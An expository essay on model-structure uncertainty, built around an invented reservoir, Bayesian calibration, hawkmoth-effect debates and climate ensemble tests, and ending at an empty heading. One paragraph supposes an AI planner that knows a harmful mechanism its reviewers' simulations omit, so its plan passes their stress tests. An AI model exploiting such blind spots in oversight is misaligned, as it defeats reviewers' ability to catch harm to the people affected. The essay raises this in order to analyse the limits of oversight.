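# Model-structure uncertainty and unknown unknowns in simulation ensembles

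## What a simulation ensemble varies and what it leaves fixed

A simulation ensemble is a set of simulation runs that differ in their parameters, their inputs or the model itself. Analysts use ensembles to explore possible futures in fields such as water supply, climate science, energy policy and military planning. One common use is the stress test, in which analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the ones in which it fails. Often all of those futures come from one model run with different parameter and input values. This is a good way to find dangerous combinations of values, but it cannot find a harm caused by a process the model does not contain, because changing the values does not add processes.

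Such a test does not cover model-structure uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model has the right variables and connects them correctly. It also leaves out unknown unknowns, which are possibilities the analysts have not thought of and so have given neither a range nor a probability.

### A reservoir in one equation

*Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty* (Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as a formal description of human knowledge about a system, and a simulation as running that model, usually to follow the system through time. An invented reservoir can illustrate the parts.

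The reservoir supplies a town and holds at most 100 million cubic metres. Each month a river brings water in, the town draws water out, some evaporates, and anything above the brim runs over a spillway into the river below the dam. The whole model is one line of bookkeeping:

storage next month = storage now + inflow − evaporation − supply to the town − spill

If the reservoir starts the month with 60 million cubic metres, the river adds 8 million, the town takes 10 million and 2% of the stored water evaporates, the next month starts with 56.8 million. A computer repeats this calculation 360 times to cover thirty years.

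The monthly inflow and the town's monthly demand are the model's inputs. The capacity of 100 million and the evaporation rate of 2% are its parameters. Its structure is the list of variables and the equation that relates them. The reported outcome, which the analysts choose, is the number of months in which the town gets less water than it demands.

In a parameter sweep, analysts run this one model many times with different values. Climate scientists call such a set of runs a perturbed-parameter ensemble. The analysts might let average inflow range from 30% below its historical level to 10% above, demand grow by up to 3% a year, and evaporation vary between 1% and 3%, then draw 10,000 combinations. (Inputs and parameters both vary here, and writers on the subject usually call uncertainty about either "parametric".) In some of the resulting futures the town never runs short of water, and in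 others the reservoir is empty by the twelfth year. But in all 10,000, water leaves only by evaporation, through the town's pipes or over the spillway.

*Decision making for transformative change* (2023), a University of Leeds review of planning studies, distinguishes three levels at which a model's structure can be wrong. The shallowest is doubt about a number that sets the strength of a relationship, such as the evaporation rate. The next is doubt about the form of a relationship, such as whether evaporation depends on the reservoir's surface area or its volume. At the deepest level, the model may have the wrong variables or connections, for example if groundwater beneath the valley exchanges water with the reservoir but the equation has no groundwater term. The review acknowledges that changing a single parameter can transform a model's behaviour, but it still classes all such changes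 as variation within one conception of the system.

### Exploratory modelling and robust decision making

Early advocates of running a doubtful model thousands of times justified the practice more carefully than it is sometimes carried out. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, written for the US Army at the RAND Corporation, Bankes (1992) distinguished models that experiments can check from those they can't. Engineers can compare a digital wind tunnel with measurements and rely on it if it predicts well, but no one can check a combat model of a third world war this way. When no such check is possible, Bankes argued, a run is a computational experiment that shows what follows from one set of assumptions, not a forecast, and the analyst should look for conclusions that hold across all the plausible models. His journal article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy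 Analysis* (1993), made the same distinction between models that consolidate knowledge in order to predict and models that people use to explore.

Robust decision making turns this idea into a planning routine. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the analysis backward. Analysts start from a plan instead of a forecast and ask which futures would make the plan fail. The main example is a real case similar to the invented reservoir. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water provider in Southern California, drew up a long-range plan that relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan.

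The agency first defined failure as any future in which the plan's total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. RAND then built a computer model of the region's water and simulated the plan to 2030 in 200 cases, each with its own assumptions about the climate, the agency's success in carrying out the plan, and social and economic conditions. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

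A statistical search for what the failures had in common identified three of the six uncertain parameters, which caused failures only in combination: precipitation at least 10% lower, a drop of at least 3% in the precipitation that percolates into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than the planners had expected. Knowing this, the agency could revise its plan. Checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acting when it grew too wide, cut failures to about 30. The version the agency chose also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, and failed in 25 cases.

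Finding the combination of three conditions is a real gain, because a planner working by hand could easily have missed it. But the figure of 25 in 200 describes how the plan performs within one model with six adjustable numbers. This limit is also part of the field's terminology. Moallemi and colleagues define a scenario in exploratory modelling as a fully specified set of values sampled from the range of the model's parameters. By that definition, a future in which the aquifer follows a different rule is not a scenario until somebody writes the rule into the model.

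Analysts can turn a structural assumption into a parameter, and doing so can reverse a conclusion. Lempert and colleagues' second example is the federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which the US Congress debated in 2007. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that compensation from none to full, along with sixteen other parameters, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of values. The reservoir's modeller could likewise add a leak to the equation, with zero as one of its possible values, so that the sweep covers leaks, but only if someone has thought that the reservoir might leak.

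Bankes states in *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* that a program that generates scenarios can support a choice between options, without forecasts, if it can generate every scenario important to the decision. He also describes how to repair a program that can't. People try to imagine challenges that would make the current plan fail, search algorithms and outside data supply others, and analysts add new dimensions of uncertainty as they are discovered. RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes also tried deliberate surprises in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Robust decision making can therefore include new mechanisms, but they come from a person's knowledge or new data, not from the sweep itself.

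### Many models in principle, usually one in practice

The founders asked for more than a parameter sweep of one model. In a 1992 note, Bankes calls for "an ensemble of models" and holds that, without experimental validation, no conclusion is safe until the analyst has examined alternatives. According to the note, the analyst can produce these by varying the parameters of a single program or by revising its structure. A small set of models is easier to build, but a large set is easier to use appropriately. Bankes also warns that modellers tend to represent in detail whatever they know how to model and to leave out the rest, a bias that no parameter sweep corrects.

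A multi-model ensemble combines models from different groups that have different structures. *Computational modelling for decision-making* explains that disagreement between related but different models can help to show whether the uncertainty comes from the choice of model or from the system itself. A sweep over variants of one model does not provide this evidence, because the variants share a structure.

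*Decision making for transformative change* examined 44 real case studies that applied robust decision making or a related method to water, power or transport infrastructure. None explicitly considered alternative models of the system. Twenty-three left out structural uncertainty, and sixteen of the remaining twenty-one treated it only as ranges of parameters. Four tried more than one mathematical form for some relationship in the model. One of those, a study of flood defences, found that the priority among actions changed with the assumed shape of the curve that links river height to the chance of a levee breach. The last study used several hydrological models, but it generated all of them by drawing parameter values from the same ranges, so the review considers them to have little structural variety.

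The review calls the result surprising because the standard definition of "deep uncertainty", which these methods are meant to handle, begins with not knowing or not agreeing on the right model. The sample is limited in that 34 of the 44 studies concern water, the search admitted only studies with a computational model, and the count provides little evidence about defence or business planning. The review also names exceptions outside the sample, including a study of radicalisation in the Netherlands that used three distinct models and a comparison of sixteen energy models of the US power sector.

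Ensembles vary parameters more than structure in large part because structure is hard and expensive to change. Analysts tend to settle on a model while still scoping a study, and testing a different structure after that often means rewriting the mathematics. The available tools also matter. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) observes that analysts can readily examine parameters, but typically study structure by comparing models whose differences make them hard to compare. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) finds many methods for parametric uncertainty but can name no particular tool for structural uncertainty in general, "except perhaps model intercomparison".

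### Three ways for a harm to escape the test

Suppose the town's engineers propose raising the dam by ten metres, and the town has enough water in all 10,000 simulation runs. The plan could still do serious harm, and what would have exposed that harm depends on why it didn't show up in the runs.

A mechanism missing from the model may still be visible in past data. If the reservoir's bed leaks and the equation has no leak in it, the records will show storage falling faster than the model predicts, by perhaps half a million cubic metres a month. An engineer who compares the two can see the gap but may blame evaporation. Raising the evaporation rate from 2% to about 2.8% will make the model match the record at the usual water level, but if the leak grows steeply with the depth of the water, the adjusted rate will be badly wrong behind a higher dam.

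A dormant mechanism, by contrast, is a causal process that has left no trace in past data because the conditions that start it have not yet occurred. For example, the valley wall just above the present waterline might contain a band of gypsum, a rock that dissolves in water, which the lake has never reached. Once the raised reservoir fills, water dissolves a channel through the gypsum, and over some years the channel widens until the lake drains into the next valley. Fifty years of perfect monthly records would not reveal this danger, because models with and without the gypsum reproduce those years equally well. The plan to raise the reservoir itself creates the condition that starts the mechanism. A dormant mechanism can still be discovered in other ways. A geologist who drilled into the wall, or who had seen a similar valley fail, could have warned the town.

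In the remaining case, the model contains the mechanism but does not report the outcome. The equation computes spill for every month. Suppose spill is the only water that the river below the dam receives. With a higher dam, the reservoir hardly ever overflows, and the river is dry for most of the year. The output of every run includes the spill figures, but the table given to the town council shows only that the town has zero months of shortage.

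The town can find the leaking bed by comparing the model's output with the record, but it needs knowledge from outside the record to find the gypsum. To account for the dry river, it only has to add a column to the table. Further runs of the same model help with none of these, and for a missing mechanism this can be proved. Real cases will be less tidy than the reservoir, because whether a mechanism counts as dormant depends on how long and how good the records are. If a single high flood touched the gypsum decades ago and somebody measured the water loss afterwards, the gypsum would belong in the visible group.

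In this example, the engineers know no more than the council's reviewers. An AI system that proposes plans (the planner) might know much more than the people and tools that must judge them (the reviewer). A planner with a superhuman grasp of geology could understand what the gypsum will do even though the reviewer's simulation has no gypsum in it. Its plan would then pass the sweep whether the planner intended the harm, was indifferent to it or had never been asked to avoid it. Structural uncertainty, as *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) defines it, already implies that "good system outcomes within the model do not ensure good real world outcomes". Human planners' plans often fail because of a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Here only the planner would know the mechanism, and the question is whether any stress test the reviewer can run would reveal it.

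## The formal argument: why more runs cannot reveal a missing mechanism

When a stress test finds no failures, either the runs happened to miss them or the model could not produce any. More runs help only in the first case, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a proposed plan fails in a fraction p of the futures that the analysts' sampling can draw. A single run misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all miss it with probability

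(1 − p)^N

If the failure occurs in one in a thousand futures, p is 0.001, and there is about a 5% chance that 3,000 runs all miss it. For 10,000 runs, the size of the reservoir sweep, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. A large sweep is therefore very good at finding rare failures that the model can produce.

If the model contains no process that leads to the failure, p is 0. The formula then gives 1 for every N, so adding runs cannot reveal the failure. Analysts sometimes replace random draws with an algorithm that searches for the worst outcome, but it can't find the failure either, because it searches only the outcomes the model can produce.

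Conversely, analysts who see no failures in 3,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.001. But this p, like the water agency's 25 failures in 200 cases, holds only within the model and the ranges the analysts chose. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) ran CovidSim, an epidemic model that helped to guide UK policy in 2020, with a budget of 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. They wrote the average prediction as conditional on the model's structure and the scenario.

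Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability from evidence, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the town's engineers think there is a 2% chance that the valley wall contains gypsum and that the raised lake would drain through it. They then run the simulation 10,000 times without a failure. To update the odds of gypsum, they multiply them by the probability of this result if the gypsum exists, divided by its probability if it doesn't. The simulation leaves out gypsum whether or not it is in the wall, so the ratio is 1 and the engineers should still think the chance is 2%. A drill core could have changed the odds, because what it contains depends on what is in the wall.

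In practice, analysts can't always tell a p of zero from a very small one. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, describe the same difficulty in finding parameter values that make a climate model match observations. If the observations confine each of five parameters to 5% of its range, the acceptable combinations fill about three ten-millionths of the space, and a million random draws will probably contain none of them. An empty result could mean that the model has a structural error, a mismatch that no parameter values remove, or only that the search was too sparse. They therefore search again at a much higher density before attributing an empty result to structural error.

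A sweep can also cover a missing mechanism by accident, if the mechanism has the same effect as an extreme parameter value. A reservoir that loses 5% of its water a month ends up just as empty whether the water evaporates or leaks, so a plan that survives very high evaporation would survive a leak of that size too. This is a good reason to choose wide parameter ranges. But it works only if the missing mechanism acts on a quantity the model already tracks, and analysts lose the benefit if they narrow the ranges to values that fit past data.

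### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small invented example shows how fitting a model to data can hide a structural error. The true relationship between a cause x and an effect y is

y = x + 0.1x²

The analysts don't know this. They have a dozen measurements at evenly spaced points between x = 0 and x = 2, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.3, and they believe that y is proportional to x. Their model is

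y = ax

They sweep a from 0.8 to 1.6 to predict the outcome at x = 20, ten times further out than their data. The runs give values from 16 to 32, but the true value is 60. Running a million values of a instead of a hundred only fills the interval between 16 and 32 more densely.

The range was reasonable. Fitting the line to the measurements typically gives a value of a near 1.16, with a standard error of 0.07, so the sweep extends about six standard errors above the best estimate. The model would need a = 3 to reach 60, but any analyst would have rejected that value because it gives y = 6 at x = 2, where the true value is 2.4.

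The error is hard to see in the measurements because the fitted slope absorbs most of the curve. Between 0 and 2, the line y = 1.16x stays within 0.09 of the true curve, which is less than a third of the random error in one measurement. A standard statistical test for curvature, set to give a false alarm 5% of the time, would detect this curve only about 8% of the time. Roughly 350 measurements over the same range would raise that chance to about 80%. A single measurement at x = 10 would also be enough, since the true value there is 20 and the fitted line gives 11.6.

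A dormant mechanism leaves no such opening. Suppose that the truth is exactly y = x up to x = 10, and that beyond this point a new term begins:

y = x + 0.4(x − 10)²

At x = 20 this also comes to 60.

| x | Truth with the curved term | Truth with the dormant term | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 8 to 16 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 16 to 32 |

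The straight-line model with a = 1 is exactly right everywhere the analysts have measured, so even another 350,000 perfect measurements below x = 10 would not reveal the missing mechanism. More data can also make the analysts overconfident, because the estimate of a settles on 1 with a shrinking error, and if they narrow their sweep of a to match, they will predict 20 with hardly any spread.

### Adding a term for what the model leaves out

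Statisticians can write the missing part into the equation without knowing what it is. In the standard version, which Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), introduced, an observation is a sum:

observation = model output at the best parameter values + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy term is an unknown function of the inputs that explicitly allows for structural error. Analysts who leave it out fit their parameters as if the model, with the right settings, would differ from the data only by measurement error. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted predictions that allow for the remaining uncertainty in the fitted parameters and correct for any inadequacy revealed by a gap between the data and even the best-fitting run. The UK's 2009 climate projections used a discrepancy estimate of this kind.

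Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tested the approach on a model about as simple as the straight line above. The model calculates the work a machine does by multiplying the effort put in by a constant efficiency. The machine's true efficiency is 0.65 at low effort, but friction, which the model omits, takes a growing share as effort rises.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports efficiency estimates from fits that ignore the discrepancy. Eleven measurements at efforts between 2 and 6 give an estimate of 0.533 with an uncertainty of 0.023. With 91 measurements, the estimate is 0.528 and the uncertainty is 0.007, about one-seventeenth of the estimate's distance from the true value. Unlimited data would give 0.529 with no uncertainty. Measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 2 would lead to 0.605, so the best-fitting efficiency depends on which efforts the analysts measure.

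Predictions go wrong in the same way. In O'Hagan's other example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. With 91 measurements from the early warming and a model that has the wrong cooling curve, analysts predict a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6, but the true peak is 12.2.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy term to the machine model, which required choosing a prior for it, a description of their beliefs before seeing the data. With a weak prior, which specified little more than a smooth curve somewhere around zero, predictions inside the range of the data were accurate and improved as data accumulated. The estimate of the efficiency became much less certain, which was more realistic, but it still missed the true value. Extra measurements didn't improve predictions outside the range of the data. Far enough outside it, the method has no information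 about the discrepancy and falls back on the original model, which omits friction.

The data constrain only the sum of the model and the discrepancy. In the curve example, a slope of 1 with a discrepancy of 0.1x² gives the true values exactly, and so does a slope of 1.16 with a discrepancy of 0.1x² − 0.16x. Every slope has a discrepancy that gives the same sum, so even perfect measurements cannot determine which pair is right. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

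A better prior did help. O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and then to become increasingly negative, as friction would make it. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic priors of this sort. But someone who writes down such a prior already knows roughly what friction does. The discrepancy term can draw only on what analysts know about the model's omissions and on gaps that the data reveal. With the dormant term above, the data between 0 and 2 show no gap, so analysts who estimate the size of the discrepancy from them would conclude that their model hardly needs a discrepancy term.

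A general allowance for error can also harm real calibrations. Yang and colleagues calibrated an atmosphere model with 34 adjustable parameters and found that tolerating structural error pushed the parameter estimates towards values that compensate for it. For example, the fit to temperature can improve while the simulated rainfall gets worse. They prefer to identify the quantities the model cannot match and leave them out of the fitting. This protects the parameter estimates, but it can catch only errors that show up in past observations.

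### When the true model is not on the list

Analysts who doubt their model can also list several and use data to compare them. They give each model a starting probability, then use Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of models that predicted the data well and lower the others. With enough informative data, the true model ends up with nearly all the probability, provided it was on the list. Statisticians call this assumption "M-closed", where M stands for the set of models. Much Bayesian work depends on this convenient assumption, including some proposals for bounding the danger of an AI system's actions.

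If the assumption is false, the calculation still runs and gives no warning. The probabilities of the listed models always add up to 1, so a model's probability can rise simply because the others fit the data worse. An unlisted model has a probability of zero, and because the theorem updates probabilities by multiplication, it stays at zero whatever the data show.

In the curve example, suppose the analysts list two models, y = x and y = 1.2x, and the truth is the curve y = x + 0.1x². They again measure only between 0 and 2. After 200 measurements, the odds in favour of y = 1.2x over y = x will usually exceed a billion to one, yet at x = 20 the favoured model gives 24 and the true value is 60. A separate test for curvature, using the same 200 measurements, would have only slightly better than an even chance of revealing that both models are wrong.

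In general, updating with a false list concentrates the probability on whichever model is closest to the truth, meaning the one that gives the data the highest log-probability on average. That average covers only the conditions under which the analysts collected data, so the winning model can predict very well from 0 to 2 and poorly at 20. The billion-to-one odds only compare two candidates with each other, and analysts would be wrong to read them as confidence in the winner's forecasts.

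Measurements taken while a mechanism is dormant can't show whether it exists, even if the list of models is complete. If the analysts list both y = x and the version with the extra term beyond x = 10, the two models fit every measurement below 10 equally well, so starting odds of 50:50 stay at 50:50 however many of these measurements they collect. Listing the mechanism still helps, because half the probability now goes to a model in which y reaches 60, and a stress test that runs both models will show the failure.

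### Whether small structural errors ruin forecasts

Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and their co-authors make the stronger claim that in a nonlinear model, where effects are not proportional to causes, even a tiny structural error can ruin a probability forecast. Many such models are chaotic, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to unrelated outcomes, which is known as the butterfly effect. Forecasters deal with it by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Frigg and his co-authors argue that no comparable remedy exists for the hawkmoth effect, a model's sensitivity to slight errors in its equations.

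In Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, the example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. If r is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, the forecaster's model for the following week is

next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule mixes 90% of this formula with 10% of a slightly different one. From any starting population, the two predictions for the next week differ by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

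Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting populations, all consistent with one noisy observation, and ran both rules on each. After two and four weeks, the two sets of results overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the wrong rule gave high probability to population levels that did not occur. To check that this was not a fluke, they repeated the exercise with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At eight weeks the forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the original experiment.

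The four-week forecasts look better, but relying on them can still be ruinous. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that uses them to set its odds. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and follow simple rules, such as always staking a tenth of their money on outcomes to which the casino gives a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. They have no information that the casino lacks. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from the 2,048 starting distributions, it usually went bankrupt within a few rounds and never lasted much beyond forty.

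Frigg and colleagues argue that the fish pond is not a special case by appealing to structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a slight change in its equations changes its behaviour only slightly. Mathematicians have shown that continuous systems in two dimensions normally have this property, but the result does not hold in general. In 1966, Stephen Smale showed that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should first give a reason to think it is structurally stable. They acknowledge knowing of no rigorous proof that forecasts from slightly wrong models must drift apart in this way.

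Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), reply that a lack of structural stability does not imply large errors. For example, a pendulum without friction would swing forever, while one with even the slightest friction eventually stops, so the frictionless equation is structurally unstable. Yet if the friction is very slight, that equation still predicts the next hundred swings well. They also object that the measure of how "close" two models are is too weak to support the conclusion, and that the fish pond is not typical of the models scientists use. In their view, only evidence about a particular model can show whether small errors in it grow.

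Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms but restate their claim conditionally: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error limits in principle the probability forecasts it can give. The 2014 article made its central claim about any nonlinear model with "only the slightest" structural error. The conditional version is easier to defend, but applying it requires finding out whether a given model is structurally unstable, which is close to the case-by-case inquiry that Nabergall and his co-authors recommend.

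The dispute matters most to people who need detailed probabilities from chaotic models. Stress tests have a simpler problem, which remains however the dispute is settled. The straight line y = ax is not chaotic, and its forecast failed because a term was missing. Nabergall and his co-authors accept that an ensemble can fail in this way. Their examples are chemistry the modellers did not include, as with the ozone layer, and processes that begin only at higher temperatures.

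We can't learn from theory alone how often this happens, because in each of these examples somebody first wrote down the truth and then built a model that lacked part of it. The argument shows that clean runs are no evidence against a missing mechanism, but not that any particular model has a harmful one. Every model leaves things out, and most omissions are probably harmless. The reservoir equation, for example, ignores the water that cattle drink from the shore. If harmful omissions are rare, 10,000 clean runs are a good reason to raise the dam, but they are a much weaker reason if such omissions are common. More runs can't show how common they are, but a record of how often the real outcome fell outside the range of every run in past ensembles can help.

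## Climate ensembles compared with observations

Climate scientists can check how often observations fall outside every run in an ensemble because they have decades of global measurements. Some of their ensembles vary the parameters of a single model, and others combine models from different centres. In 2013, one team compared three multi-model and six single-model ensembles with observations. The observations looked like one more member of each multi-model ensemble, but most of the single-model ensembles were too narrow to include them.

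### The nine ensembles

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, often 100 to 300 km wide, and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with sets of simplified equations, called schemes. These contain adjustable numbers, such as the speed at which ice particles fall. Two versions of one model may differ only in these numbers, while models from different centres usually also differ in their schemes, grids and numerical methods.

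The multi-model ensembles came from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. The team used 28 models from its fifth phase, CMIP5, and 16 from its third, CMIP3, all of which coupled an atmosphere model to a full ocean model. Ten more CMIP3 models had a simplified ocean.

Five of the single-model ensembles were parameter sweeps: two of British models (HadCM3 and its simpler relative HadSM3), one of an American model and two of successive versions of the Japanese model MIROC. The sixth changed some of the structure by using either the older or the newer MIROC version of each of three schemes (vertical mixing, cloud particles and convection), which gave eight models.

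The team compared observations with maps of nine variables averaged over several years: surface air temperature, sea-level pressure, rainfall and six measures of the sunlight and heat passing through the top of the atmosphere. For three of the ensembles, they also checked the temperature trend from 1960 to 1999.

### How a rank histogram works

The main test used a rank histogram, which shows whether observations behave like one more member of an ensemble. Suppose four models simulate the average July temperature at a weather station and give 14, 15, 17 and 18 °C. The real temperature can fall in one of five slots: below all four values, in one of the three gaps between them, or above all four. A reading of 16 °C goes in the middle slot. The analyst repeats this at 100 stations and counts the readings in each slot.

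If the real climate resembles a fifth model from the same source, every slot is equally likely and each gets about 20 readings. If the models are too alike, the real temperature is often lower or higher than all of them, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they differ too much, most readings fall in the middle slots and the histogram is dome-shaped.

| Invented ensemble | Below all models | Second slot | Middle slot | Fourth slot | Above all models |
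|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Too narrow | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Too wide | 8 | 22 | 40 | 22 | 8 |

Even with a good ensemble, 40% of observations should fall outside the models' range if there are four models, and about 7% if there are 28. Only a higher percentage is evidence against the ensemble.

Stations near each other have similar temperatures, so 100 readings may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. This greatly affects tests of whether a histogram is flat. If the readings in the "too narrow" row are all independent, an ensemble with the right spread would produce such uneven counts less than once in a million tries. If the 100 readings are equivalent to only ten independent ones, it would do so about 44% of the time, and the U shape would not show that the ensemble is too narrow.

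The 2013 team had thousands of grid points on each map, but earlier work on CMIP3 had put the number of independent readings for temperature, pressure and rainfall at only 4 to 11. The team estimated it separately for each ensemble, from the patterns that distinguish the members' maps:

independent readings = 1 / (f₁² + f₂² + f₃² + …)

Here f₁ is the share of the variation between members that the largest pattern explains, f₂ the share for the next largest, and so on. The result is 1 if a single pattern explains all the variation, and 10 if ten patterns explain equal shares of it. The team then adjusted the estimate upwards, because estimates from small ensembles tend to be too low.

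### Where the observations fell

None of the multi-model ensembles failed the test, either on all nine variables together or on any one of them. Their histograms were slightly domed, which suggests that the ensembles were a little too wide, but the dome would have been statistically significant only with about twice as many independent readings.

Most of the single-model ensembles produced U-shaped rank histograms. Over large areas of the globe, all runs of the same model were too high or all were too low. Five of the six ensembles failed the test on the nine variables together, although HadCM3 was so close to the 5% threshold that it would have passed with a slightly lower estimate of the number of independent readings.

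Only the eight-member ensemble with exchanged schemes clearly passed the histogram test. Its structural variety may be the reason, since its histograms had smaller peaks at the ends than those of the two MIROC sweeps. But a histogram with only nine bins is also a weak test, and this ensemble did poorly on a second comparison.

A rank shows only which side of a model the observation is on, so the team also measured how far apart the maps were. In the multi-model ensembles, the observations were about as far from the models as the models were from each other. In the single-model ensembles, including the one with exchanged schemes, the runs were close together and the observations were generally well outside the group. For several variables, such as temperature and pressure, the runs of a single model were about as accurate on average as the CMIP models, but they were more alike and so tended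 to be wrong in the same places.

Part of the single-model ensembles' poor performance may be due to the choice of parameters rather than the fixed structure. These ensembles did especially badly on sea-level pressure, which depends on the movement of air, and modellers had generally not varied the parameters that control this movement. None of the modellers had designed an ensemble to pass this test. One MIROC sweep failed despite having about as many independent patterns as the CMIP ensembles. A broader sweep might have done better, so the results don't show the best that a sweep could do.

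The multi-model result also calls for some caution, because the modellers already knew the climate against which their models were compared, and some had probably used the same observations to tune them. Tuning pulls an ensemble towards the data, which could explain the slight dome. It can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of ensemble, though, because modellers had also tuned several of the narrow single-model ensembles. And with so few independent readings, an ensemble could have passed and still be wrong in ways that a stronger test would catch.

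### The case for parameter sweeps

The opinion paper *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles* (Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues, April 2026) argues that climate science undervalues parameter sweeps. It cites studies in which variants of one model differ about as much as models from different centres do, for example in how aerosols (fine particles in the air) affect the energy the Earth absorbs.

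They also think that multi-model ensembles can be too narrow. A centre normally submits its best-tuned version to CMIP and leaves out others that may be just as plausible. The older MIROC model entered CMIP3 with a climate sensitivity of 4 °C, meaning that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm its climate by that much. Later ensembles built from the model showed that sensitivities from 4 to 10 °C were consistent with its formulation. CMIP3 therefore included only the bottom of this range, which made the projections look more certain than they were.

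Observations are often not enough to choose between such variants. Carslaw and colleagues describe an American model for which several settings matched the present climate but gave very different temperature histories. In an aerosol model, even almost perfect measurements of aerosols would have done little to narrow the estimates of their effect on the climate, because changes in one parameter could offset changes in another. Hydrologists and climate scientists call this equifinality. The same difficulty arises in calibrating a model with a discrepancy term, but here it is between parameters within a single structure.

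These results are compatible with the 2013 comparison, because an ensemble can be wide and still miss the truth. When MIROC's developers replaced several of its schemes, the new model had a climate sensitivity of 2.6 °C, well below the range of 4 to 10 °C. In *Investigating Parametric Dependence of Climate Feedbacks in the Atmospheric Component of CNRM-CM6-1*, Peatier, Sanderson and colleagues (2022) found variants of a French model with sensitivities from 3.8 to 10.1 °C, though those at the extremes had large errors in the present climate. That range is more than six degrees wide, but it excludes 3 °C, the best estimate published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2021.

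Carslaw and colleagues recommend that future multi-model comparisons include selected variants of each model. For a stress test, this seems better than choosing between the two kinds of ensemble, because an ensemble with only one tuned version of each model would miss the bad parameter combinations that a sweep is good at finding.

### Using a sweep to find structural error

A parameter sweep can also expose structural error if even a thorough search never reproduces a measured value. Carslaw and colleagues add a less obvious sign, where the model can match each of two observations separately but only with incompatible parameter values. Researchers found such conflicts between cloud properties in the UK Earth System Model after varying 37 parameters and evaluating a million variants.

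Researchers can't run a climate model a million times, so they run it perhaps a hundred times and fit an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts the output for untried parameter values. According to Carslaw and colleagues, five to ten runs per parameter are typically enough for a useful emulator.

A model with one parameter shows how researchers can separate structural error from bad tuning. Suppose the model always gives two towns the same temperature, which the parameter raises or lowers. The real temperatures are 16 and 20 °C. A run at 15 °C is wrong by 1 and 5 degrees, so its mean squared error is 13. The best setting, 18 °C, is wrong by 2 degrees in each town, so its mean squared error is 4. Better tuning removes 9 of the 13 units, and the other 4 are structural error, because no setting can give the towns different temperatures.

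Peatier, Sanderson and Terray (2024), in *Exploration of diverse solutions for the calibration of imperfect climate models*, made this kind of separation for the atmospheric part of the same French model. They ran it 102 times with different values of 30 parameters. Each run simulated 1979 to 1981 and produced a temperature map with 32,768 points. They identified the patterns by which the maps differed, then calculated how much of the model's error those patterns could account for.

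Even with every pattern included, an average of 26% of the mean squared temperature error remained. Some of the smaller patterns were mostly noise that the emulator could not predict from the parameters. With only the 18 main patterns, 37% remained.

Peatier and colleagues next used the emulator to predict the model's results for 100,000 new parameter combinations. On one of the five largest patterns, the observations lay outside the range of all 100,000 predictions. They conclude that the model has a structural bias in that pattern, which tuning can't remove.

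They also chose twelve promising combinations and ran them in the real model. One crashed, and the other eleven had a smaller overall temperature error than the developers' hand-tuned version. The improvements came from different compromises. For example, one variant matched the first and third patterns almost exactly but did worse on the second, fourth and fifth. The four variants they examined most closely still shared errors over the Himalayas, the Andes, the mountains of North America and central Africa.

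This result shows where the model is wrong but not why. Peatier and colleagues say the cause could be missing processes, a coarse grid, mistaken assumptions within a scheme, or parameters that nobody varied. If it is the unvaried parameters, a larger sweep would solve the problem. Their emulator was also linear and predicted some variants much better than others.

### An automated search for conflicts

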